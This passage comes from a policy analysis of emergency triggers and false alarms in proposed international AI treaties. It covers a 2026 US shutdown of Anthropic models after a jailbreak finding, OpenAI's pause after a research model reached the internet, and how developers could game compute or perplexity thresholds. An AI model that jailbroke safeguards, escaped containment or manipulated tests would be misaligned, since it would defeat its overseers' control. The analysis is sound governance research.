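Developers would also respond to the deadline. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which builds on the MIRI draft, points out that companies expecting a restriction to expire can spend the remaining time preparing to expand. Finke is discussing the end of a whole agreement, but developers could do the same during a thirty-day change. They could collect data, test their code on small runs and apply for approvals, then start large runs as soon as the old limits return.

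### A pause with no end date

Article IV also gives the technical body a second emergency power. If monitoring of a training run reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the body can pause that run or a whole class of runs. The pause continues until the body considers the runs safe and lifts it, or a Council member vetoes it, whereas a lower limit ends if governments do nothing.

An open-ended pause is easier to justify for a single run than for the whole industry. A false alarm would set back only one developer, and signs of danger in a particular model are better evidence of danger than a general worry about a new method.

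The draft does not limit how broad a class of runs the technical body may pause, so the body could presumably pause all runs above 10²³ FLOP. This would have the same effect as lowering the limit, but without the thirty-day deadline. A Director-General who expected the Council to let a lower limit lapse would have a reason to pause the class instead. Drafters could prevent this by applying the deadline to any pause that covers more than one named run.

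Article VII could do even more harm. If the technical body decides that inspectors cannot tell what a group of AI chips is doing, the owner must switch them off until better verification is available. This protects against secret training, but it would also stop people from using existing models on those chips. The shutdown has no fixed end date either.

### Is a limit that is too high really far worse?

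Scher and colleagues start with low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because they believe setting a limit too high would have massive effects. That mistake is also hard to correct, since states would then have to control who runs a dangerous model as well as who trains new ones.

The argument is strongest if the possible loss is extinction, and the drafters consider even a 10% chance of that unacceptable. In the worked example, each year of restraint is a loss of 1 and a disaster is a loss of 50, so a fully effective limit against a 10% danger would avert an expected loss of 5, enough to justify five years of restraint. But the drafters think a halt might need to last for decades, and twenty years would be justified only if the loss from a disaster were above 200. Someone who expects extinction will put the loss far higher than that, but someone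 who expects a severe but survivable disaster may not.

The drafters concede that their agreement would have costs:

- **Lost benefits:** People would go without some useful AI capabilities.
- **Economic losses:** Companies and financial markets would suffer.
- **The American lead:** The US would give up its technological advantage.
- **Secrets:** Inspections might expose sensitive information.
- **Abuse of power:** Governments could misuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers.

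Exemptions would reduce the first two. For example, the technical body could allow medical or self-driving projects above 10²⁴ FLOP, although either government could veto that. But China would gain if the US lost its lead, so that matters less to the total loss than to whether the US would approve another cut on day 30.

The most serious objection is the risk of authoritarian abuse, since an oppressive government may be hard to remove. Scher and colleagues answer that this risk is greater without an agreement, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, and perhaps only one to ten people would control it. But this answer assumes that developers would learn to make such a system obey, and Scher and colleagues do not expect that to happen in time, so their case still rests mainly on the risk of extinction.

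They also recognise that the body could raise false alarms. In their notes on Article XIV, they cite the risk of "misguided restrictions that inconvenience the public for little-to-no benefit" as a reason for careful review. A restriction that delays a medical treatment would do more harm than "inconvenience" suggests.

The safety margin has shrunk since the drafters chose the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, which they based on methods from mid-2025. If training efficiency has tripled each year since August 2025, a run at the limit in December 2026 would achieve what 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP achieved then, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used. If efficiency has grown tenfold each year, the run would match about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, so developers would have to cut them at least a hundredfold to comply. Adopting the same limit today would therefore give less protection than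 the drafters intended and disrupt the industry more than it would have when they wrote the draft.

### What changed between versions

MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, keeps the same limits, the unanimous Council, and its members' vetoes. It describes emergency changes as lasting "up to thirty days", which suggests that a veto could end such a change early.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. That version has the same training limits and thirty-day emergency power, but it gives the final decision to a much larger group.

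| | Book version | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The US and China, with room for others |
| Keeping an emergency change | Majority vote if members reach no consensus within 24 hours | Consensus, so one veto ends it |
| Starting a run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Silence from the agency for 30 days counts as approval | Both inspectors must approve in writing |
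| Granting an exemption | Two-thirds vote of the Council | The technical body decides, subject to a veto |

In the book version, ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to keep an emergency change even if the US and China both opposed it. No single government could protect its own companies by ending a justified measure. But a superpower that lost such a vote over what it saw as a false alarm might leave the treaty, and the other would then have little reason to stay. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller Council by arguing that it reflects where power over AI lies and that fewer members can act more flexibly.

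The November draft makes a general restriction harder to keep, but it also makes an individual run harder to start. Under the book version, a dangerous run could proceed if an overworked agency failed to answer, although the agency could extend its review as often as it liked. Under the November draft, a run cannot start until both inspectors agree.

### Yearly reviews, safety institutes and waiting periods

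*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, by Miotti and Wasil, relies instead on a yearly review by the states. It would ban models above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. States would also prepare and test emergency plans for stopping a dangerous training run, but these plans would enforce the existing limit, not lower it. A yearly review gives governments time to catch a false alarm. But if efficiency jumps just after a meeting, they may not respond for a year unless they agree to meet sooner.

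The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues propose, gives more power to national AI safety institutes. The institutes would set and revise the computation threshold above which models need audits. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, states would have to make sure its development stopped. That duty would not depend on a new vote by governments, so it is close to a binding trigger.

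Its standard of proof is unclear, though. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the duty to pause applies if they determine that the model does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on the institutes. If they are uncertain about a model, it fails the first test but does not trigger the second. Putting the burden on the developer would produce more false alarms, while putting it on the institutes would produce more missed triggers. Security rules may also prevent an institute from examining foreign models in depth. The US might then have to trust a Chinese institute's findings about a Chinese model, and vice versa.

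Shlomit Wagman of Harvard Kennedy School would have the US and China agree on warning signs in advance. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests several:

- AI does a rapidly growing share of AI research without human help.
- Models make more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests.
- Models move sharply towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities.
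- Developers use unusually large amounts of additional computation.
- Humans can see less of what increasingly independent systems are doing.

If the agreed signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, companies would slow or stop certain development steps. The two governments would agree on this response before either knew whose companies it would hurt. But someone would still have to judge whether safeguards were keeping up, and much of the evidence would come from the companies.

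Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favours a waiting period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* followed in November with principles for legislation. One of them would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

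Such a wait would apply to every new frontier model, whether or not anyone suspected a danger. Since nobody would be raising an alarm, experts would lose little credibility when a model turned out to be harmless. Companies could also plan for the delay. But if testers needed 100 days to find a problem, a 90-day wait would end too soon, and they would have no power under the rule to hold the model back. A treaty could combine the wait with the thirty-day power, so that testers had time to find a danger and the technical body could act on what they found.

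### When developers can game the measure

A trigger based on a measurement gives developers a reason to influence the result. Suppose a treaty measured models by their perplexity and required a developer to show adequate safeguards before its models could pass a set limit.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model predicts N words or word fragments one at a time and gives the i-th correct one probability pᵢ, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gave every correct word a one-in-ten chance would score 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Lower scores mean better prediction, so a limit would apply once a model's score fell far enough.

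A developer close to the limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software, for instance, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The model's perplexity could then stay above the limit while its abilities grew, without setting off the trigger.

Gaming can also cause false alarms, as when a developer tunes a model to the test that a trigger relies on. Whether gaming leads to a false alarm or a missed trigger depends on what the developer gains from the score. A developer that wants customers will try to make its model look more capable, while one that wants to stay below a limit will try to make it look less capable.

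Computation is harder to disguise because inspectors can count chips. Developers might try to understate their computation by training with less precise arithmetic, so the MIRI draft counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher. It also treats small groups of chips as one cluster if they work together. But its definitions do not add up successive rounds of later training, so a developer could repeatedly train an existing model in runs just below 10²² FLOP, none of which would need approval, and eventually exceed 10²³ FLOP in total.

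Finke warns that people may also game the conditions for lifting restrictions. Companies that want to resume development will try to meet the conditions whether or not AI has become safer. If lifting the restrictions requires a period without AI incidents, someone who wants to keep the restrictions could deliberately cause incidents.

The result of a safety test can depend heavily on who conducts it. In an experiment that Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have lifted restrictions on a model whose safeguards members of the public could defeat in days.

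Finke's own solution is to leave the conditions open at first. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If states could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This gives researchers time to develop better measures, but unlike the MIRI draft, which has no end date, it also gives companies a date to prepare for.

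### Rules that wait for confirmed harm

Waiting until AI has hurt someone is the surest way to avoid false alarms, but a rule that does this will miss triggers by design. Gomez, Harré and colleagues found this problem in laws that require companies to report AI incidents (*Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, 2026). Under the EU's AI Act, an event generally counts as a serious incident only after harm has occurred. California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced models, treats the removal of a model's weights from the developer's control as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

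A company may discover that someone has copied its model but not see what the copy is used for, so it would not know that it had a duty to report. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that by the time harm from a copied model comes to light, it may be too late to intervene.

Gomez and colleagues would act before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the developing risk and the resulting harm. They would apply this rule to stolen model weights, help with weapons of mass destruction, and a developer's loss of control over a model. The emergency powers in the MIRI draft do not require confirmed harm either.

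The researchers tested an eight-part procedure on ten incidents. It called for an international response to five, an alert for two and no action on three. One of the five was a wave of sexualised fake images that users created with the chatbot Grok, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. The procedure caught the problem by assessing the images together, because each one alone might rate as only moderately harmful. SB 53 has no rule for adding up related incidents.

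The test covered only ten cases, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement. The researchers also chose mostly known incidents, so the test provides little evidence of how often their procedure would raise a false alarm over the many harmless events a real system would have to sort through.

OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues point out that if any harm of this kind counted as an emergency, the alarm would never stop and governments would learn nothing from it. Excluding such harm altogether would mean missing a serious problem. They suggest that governments instead respond to unusual changes in its frequency, severity or distribution, much as banks watch for fraud losses that exceed a set tolerance.

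A treaty's technical body could treat training efficiency similarly, lowering the limits on a regular schedule to offset expected progress and saving the emergency power for jumps well above the trend. But it would need good data to identify the trend. Gomez and colleagues note that AI developers can usually see a hazard first but have the least incentive to report it. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would examine the code and data for runs above 10²² FLOP. For smaller runs, the technical body would have to depend on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to learn that a new method worked.

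## Alarms raised about AI models, 2019 to 2026

In June 2026, a tip from Amazon led the US government to act against two AI models within about a day. Drafters of AI treaties want emergency powers to work about that fast, so the episode is the closest thing yet to a trial of such powers. But it involved one government acting against one of its own companies, and it restricted the use of finished models, not their training. The other alarms discussed here came from developers, beginning with OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019. No international body ordered any of these steps, so they offer only indirect evidence of how a treaty's technical body would perform.

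### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only a small group of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was open to everyone but had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. At launch, Anthropic called Fable "safe for general use".

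A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government test advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out a mandatory licence. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the agencies had not had time to set up the tests. However, Anthropic had already worked with US officials to probe Fable's safeguards. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says the government knew the release date and did not object. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person who says officials approved the launch.

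Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. While testing Fable, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. By Friday morning, at least five more companies had called officials, according to Axios.

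Accounts of Friday differ. IAPP relates that a senior White House official told Politico the government turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat. The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was hard to reach. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), an official recalls hearing that Amodei was at a wellness retreat, and a source close to the company denies there was a retreat.

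A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

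Talks in Washington had stalled by the following Tuesday. On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed a list of trusted US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, after 18 days, it withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

### The reasons given and the terms of the reversal

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Both accounts can be true, since Lutnick could name the feared users without describing what Amazon had found.

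One official gave a further reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

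Each reason implies a different duration for the controls. If the danger was the jailbreak, the controls could end once Anthropic had repaired the safeguard. If it was the weakness of the government's defences, the controls should have lasted until agencies had strengthened them. If it was use by foreign military intelligence, the controls have no natural end, because those users will always want better tools.

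The reported terms of the reversal mostly fit the first reason. Lutnick's letter of 26 June found "appropriate safeguards" for trusted partners, as Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports. In the final letter, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to do:

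- look for security risks in the models and address them
- work with the government on standards and releases, including those of future models
- report malicious activity

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models. The controls lasted less than three weeks, but these commitments have no announced end date. A treaty body that lifts an emergency limit in return for promises could also create obligations that outlast the limit, even if the alarm was false.

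### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Those users still had Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, so they lost one generation of improvement. Security teams had more to lose, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, they argued that the order took the best tools from defenders while Chinese models with public weights were only months behind.

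Using export controls made the restriction broader than the stated fear. Officials were worried about hostile intelligence services, which Anthropic says it was already keeping out. Controls on all foreign nationals also affected allied governments and foreign-born engineers in San Francisco, and then everyone else, because nobody could separate foreign users from the rest. Rozenshtein points out that such controls could keep Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the repair, but considers the legal basis plausible. It is unclear, though, whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. An emergency rule borrowed from another field can turn a narrow worry into a general shutdown, which makes a false alarm much more harmful.

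The timing was bad for Anthropic, which was preparing to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, suggested that investors might now doubt whether the government would let it stay at the cutting edge.

The US also risked losing customers abroad. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes how the order conflicted with the US programme to sell allies complete packages of American AI. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), other countries could take the order as a warning not to rely on American models in the long term.

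Some of the disruption continued after Fable came back, because the new classifier more often flags harmless requests during ordinary coding and passes them to a weaker model. Before the government's larger false alarm, Anthropic had already accepted many small ones by setting its classifiers to block requests that were probably benign, so that fewer dangerous requests would get through.

### Was it a false alarm?

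Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with weaker models. Many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how a flaw could be exploited. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

If this is right, withdrawing Fable did almost nothing to prevent the harm Amazon's report pointed to, because an attacker could have used another model that was still available. The fraction of the loss averted (*k* in the worked example) would have been close to zero, and the order would have done more harm than good.

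Some outsiders agreed. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings, because the researchers had used the model as ordinary defenders would. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's AI centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic had a strong interest in the answer, and it is the source of both the comparison and the account of the testers' conclusions.

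The argument for the order starts from what officials knew on 12 June. Amazon had found a gap in the safeguards on a model whose hacking abilities Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. What friendly researchers obtained within days of the launch may be a poor guide to what a hostile intelligence service could obtain with more time. Anthropic also expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. And a senior official said that the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings, according to the website We Got This Covered's summary of Politico's reporting.

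The order's short duration also counts in its favour. On the worked example's figures, eighteen days of restraint would do about 0.05 of harm, so a suspension that averted the whole loss of 50 would be worth making at a 0.1% chance of danger. If attackers could turn to other models and the suspension averted only 2% of the loss, the chance would have to be about 5% to justify it. These numbers are invented and do not describe Fable, but they illustrate why it matters whether other models have the same abilities. Officials believed that the jailbreak gave access to abilities no other model on the market had, while Anthropic believed that it exposed no such abilities.

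The alarm about Amazon's specific finding was probably false, judging by the evidence published since. It is harder to say whether a worse jailbreak would have followed. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June, but the public had been unable to use the model for most of that time. Fable's record since July is not enough to tell either, because the model returned with different safeguards.

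The officials could have learned more before acting. Anthropic told them on Friday that other models could do the same, and they could probably have checked this within a day or two by giving the same tasks to GPT-5.5. But there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its current proposal scores four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could obtain it. If Anthropic's tests are sound, Amazon's finding would score low on the first of these.

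### The suspicion of a political motive

Many observers doubted that the order was only about security. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon named Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American business before. A federal judge concluded that this was an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center, and the legal fight was still going on in June. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls when they came.

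Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the administration's priority was now apparently "first and foremost taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026)). The administration reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models because, according to one official, no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

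Allies of the administration denied a political motive, and some later events support their denial. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, which would be odd if it wanted to destroy the company. It also asked OpenAI, whose chief executive Sam Altman was on better terms with Trump, to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI did so on 26 June and received permission for a broad release around 8 July.

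The security agencies also had grievances. The Washington Post, as relayed by Herrera and Nolan, reported that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive access to Mythos, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. This makes spite less necessary as an explanation, but it also suggests that Amazon's tip gave officials an occasion to do something they were already considering.

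### What the missing explanation did to trust

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted soon afterwards that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Secrecy is normal for such letters, which the Commerce Department often uses to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese customers. But this order affected the public, who learned the government's reasons from leaks and from the company it had acted against. Just Security argued that the department could end speculation about its motives by explaining the threat, what would remove it, and whether other models had the same weakness.

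People with very different politics made similar complaints. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but finds little reason to give the administration the benefit of the doubt, given its secrecy and history of retaliation. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) complains that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) suggests that even the administration did not know what it required. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) reported in October that the government still had not published its framework for testing new models.

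These critics object more to a decision that no outsider could check than to a mistaken forecast. Unlike the usual cry-wolf effect, such a decision can do damage even if the alarm was correct. It also removes the main remedy, explaining what went wrong.

Officials lost trust in Anthropic too. They thought it had dismissed their concerns, and one source told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness". Fortune (2026) reported a warning that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Amazon employees joked that their employer had "snitched" on Anthropic. If companies share less about weaknesses in their own models, or hesitate to report those in a partner's, officials will have less evidence next time and may miss a real danger.

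All of this is testimony, much of it from people who already disliked licensing or the administration. Nobody has measured the loss of trust, though researchers have measured it for tornado warnings. In the short run, companies actually became more obedient. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 when asked, although Altman said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers". One person told Axios that companies would no longer dare to cross the White House.

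Days before the order, Anthropic's Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model that independent assessment had found unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the shutdown, the company repeated that it wanted the government to have this power, but under a clear and transparent process set by law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly described the result as the worst version of a licensing regime. The R Street Institute feared that arbitrary use would discredit export controls. People who accept the need for restrictions may therefore still oppose the next one because of how the government handled this one.

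### GPT-2 and its long afterlife

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. It published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam and to impersonate others. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Newspapers simplified this to say that the AI was "too dangerous to release".

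OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then, withholding the model had become much less effective, because in August two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had built one of the same size with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

Criticism began within days of the announcement. In a blog post titled *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton attacked how OpenAI had presented its work to the press. Hugh Zhang argued in *The Gradient* that OpenAI should release the model, since society had learned to live with Photoshop. As far more capable models came out and machine-written propaganda did not overwhelm anyone as feared, GPT-2 became a stock example for people who think AI companies exaggerate dangers, whether from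 alarmism or for publicity. Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, so sceptics can easily compare the two cases when Anthropic holds a model back.

The comparison is weaker than the people who use it suggest. OpenAI's caution did little harm, since it delayed one text generator by nine months, and the staged release gave researchers time to study misuse. The harmlessness of a 2019 text generator is also little evidence about the danger of a model that can break into computers. But people rarely remember an alarm's caveats. OpenAI had expressed a doubt, and critics have spent years arguing against it as if OpenAI had been certain. A treaty's technical body would run the same risk if it lowered a training limit because of a 15% chance of danger and the public heard only that a catastrophe was coming.

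### Safeguards switched on in doubt

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, as a precaution. Anthropic's own policy requires these protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer clearly rule out the possibility.

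Like part of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a model is safe, but here false alarms do little harm. Customers could still use Opus 4 for almost everything, because the new filters covered only a narrow range of weapons-related questions. Most of the extra work fell to Anthropic, which added more than 100 security controls to make the model's weights harder to steal.

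Anthropic said that it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them. Instead, it released later models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the same standard, which makes the original decision hard to judge. If nobody builds a weapon with Opus 4, the filters may have prevented it, or the model may never have been capable enough to help. Still, a measure with such small drawbacks can be reasonable even if nobody ever learns whether it was needed.

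### Mythos Preview and the charge of hype

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because of its hacking abilities. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it first gave access to 12 US companies so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers found them. About 40 more US companies followed. Foreign governments and businesses also wanted access, fearing that their own software would stay exposed. The precaution created a division between protected and unprotected countries, which could cause serious conflict within a treaty.

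In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice. Anthropic therefore had reason to be concerned about attacks, but the evidence was weaker for the discovery of flaws, which its public warning had emphasized.

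The restriction could give defenders roughly seven months to repair their software. If other developers kept to the trend, they would reach the same level by about November 2026 whatever Anthropic did, and defenders would have less time if a rival moved faster. Anthropic sold a safeguarded model of the same class after only two months.

In June, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that kept describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it, as Kahn reports. On this view, Anthropic's warning unintentionally gave the government its justification for the export controls. If developers conclude that honest warnings hurt their business, fewer will give them.

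### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had already announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning in August. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that its most advanced training now has no live internet access, that its strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

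This alarm differed from the others because a model had already got past a barrier, so OpenAI did not have to predict whether one would. It remained uncertain how much harm could have followed. The company used the pause to repair a known fault and could resume once it had done so, whereas a pause ordered because of a general fear has no comparable end point.

OpenAI bore the direct losses from the pause, mainly idle researchers and delayed models. It also decided when the work could restart, and had a commercial reason to restart quickly. Although outsiders can judge the new controls, they cannot test what would have happened in September without the pause.

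### Comparing the alarms

| Alarm | Who raised it | Who paid | How it ended | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | Researchers who wanted the full model | Full release after nine months | The feared misuse did not appear, but the delay was cheap |
| ASL-3, 2025 | Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic | Later models kept the protections | Unknown |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic and organisations without access | A safeguarded model went on sale after two months | Better supported for exploiting flaws than for finding them |
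| Export controls, June 2026 | Amazon and other companies, then the US government | Anthropic, its users and security teams | The government lifted them after 18 days, in return for commitments | Probably false about the specific finding, unknown about the wider danger |
| Training pause, September 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Training resumed after 11 days with new controls | The breach was real, its likely consequences unknown |

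In three of the four company cases, all except GPT-2, the developer that raised the alarm also bore at least part of the resulting burden. This burden discourages developers from raising needless alarms, although they may gain publicity from one. It also tempts them to overlook real dangers. A treaty body, like the Commerce Department, would place the burden of its decisions on others. It would have less reason than a developer to stay silent, but those who bore the burden would have more reason to question its motives.

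That suspicion could be worse between countries. The US government was already fighting Anthropic in court when it issued the June order, and observers still disagree about why it acted. Under a treaty, the first evidence about a Chinese model might come from American intelligence, or the first evidence about an American model from Chinese intelligence. The technical body would need to test such a claim itself and publish as much of the result as security allowed. It would also have less power than the US government to enforce an unpopular decision. Anthropic obeyed within five hours because Lutnick threatened criminal penalties, but a state that felt wronged could veto the next change or leave the treaty.

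These five cases are all alarms that somebody raised, so they cannot show how often people miss a trigger, but they give some idea of how long a review takes. The June restrictions ended within the thirty days that the MIRI draft allows for an emergency change. However, the reviewers had the model, Amazon's report and a developer eager to help them finish. Inspectors following up a rumour about a secret training run might have none of these.

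## The World Health Organization: swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014

The World Health Organization (WHO) has run a global alarm system for disease outbreaks since 2007, and critics have accused it of both errors. They said it frightened the world over a mild flu in 2009, and that it let Ebola spread through West Africa for months in 2014 before declaring an emergency. Many people argue that WHO hesitated over Ebola because of the criticism over flu. If they are right, this is a rare documented case of a supposed false alarm helping to cause a missed trigger in an international body.

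### How the alarm works

WHO declares health emergencies under the International Health Regulations, a legal agreement that binds almost every country. A state that detects a dangerous outbreak must tell WHO. The Director-General then asks an emergency committee of outside experts for advice on whether the outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that threatens other countries and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General makes the final decision and, after declaring an emergency, issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers or isolating patients.

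The recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends or replaces them, but the emergency itself has no expiry date. During the Ebola epidemic of 2026, WHO issued its first recommendations on 22 May (WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026)), a second set on 24 August (WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026)) and a third on 27 November. The deadline makes WHO review the evidence about four times a year. But the Director-General both declares the emergency and decides whether to renew the recommendations, whereas governments decide on renewal under the MIRI draft's thirty-day emergency power.

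A WHO declaration is an advisory trigger because states can ignore the accompanying recommendations without penalty. A committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reviewed the system after the flu pandemic. Its report, WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), called the lack of enforceable sanctions the most important structural weakness of the regulations. However, an advisory trigger can have binding effects when others write it into their contracts, as governments and vaccine makers did before 2009.

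### Swine flu spreads fast and kills fewer than feared

A new H1N1 flu virus appeared in North America in April 2009. On 25 April, Director-General Margaret Chan declared the first emergency under the regulations. WHO had a separate scale of six pandemic phases, and Chan announced the highest, Phase 6, on 11 June. Phase 6 meant that the virus was spreading through communities in more than one region of the world, regardless of how deadly it was.

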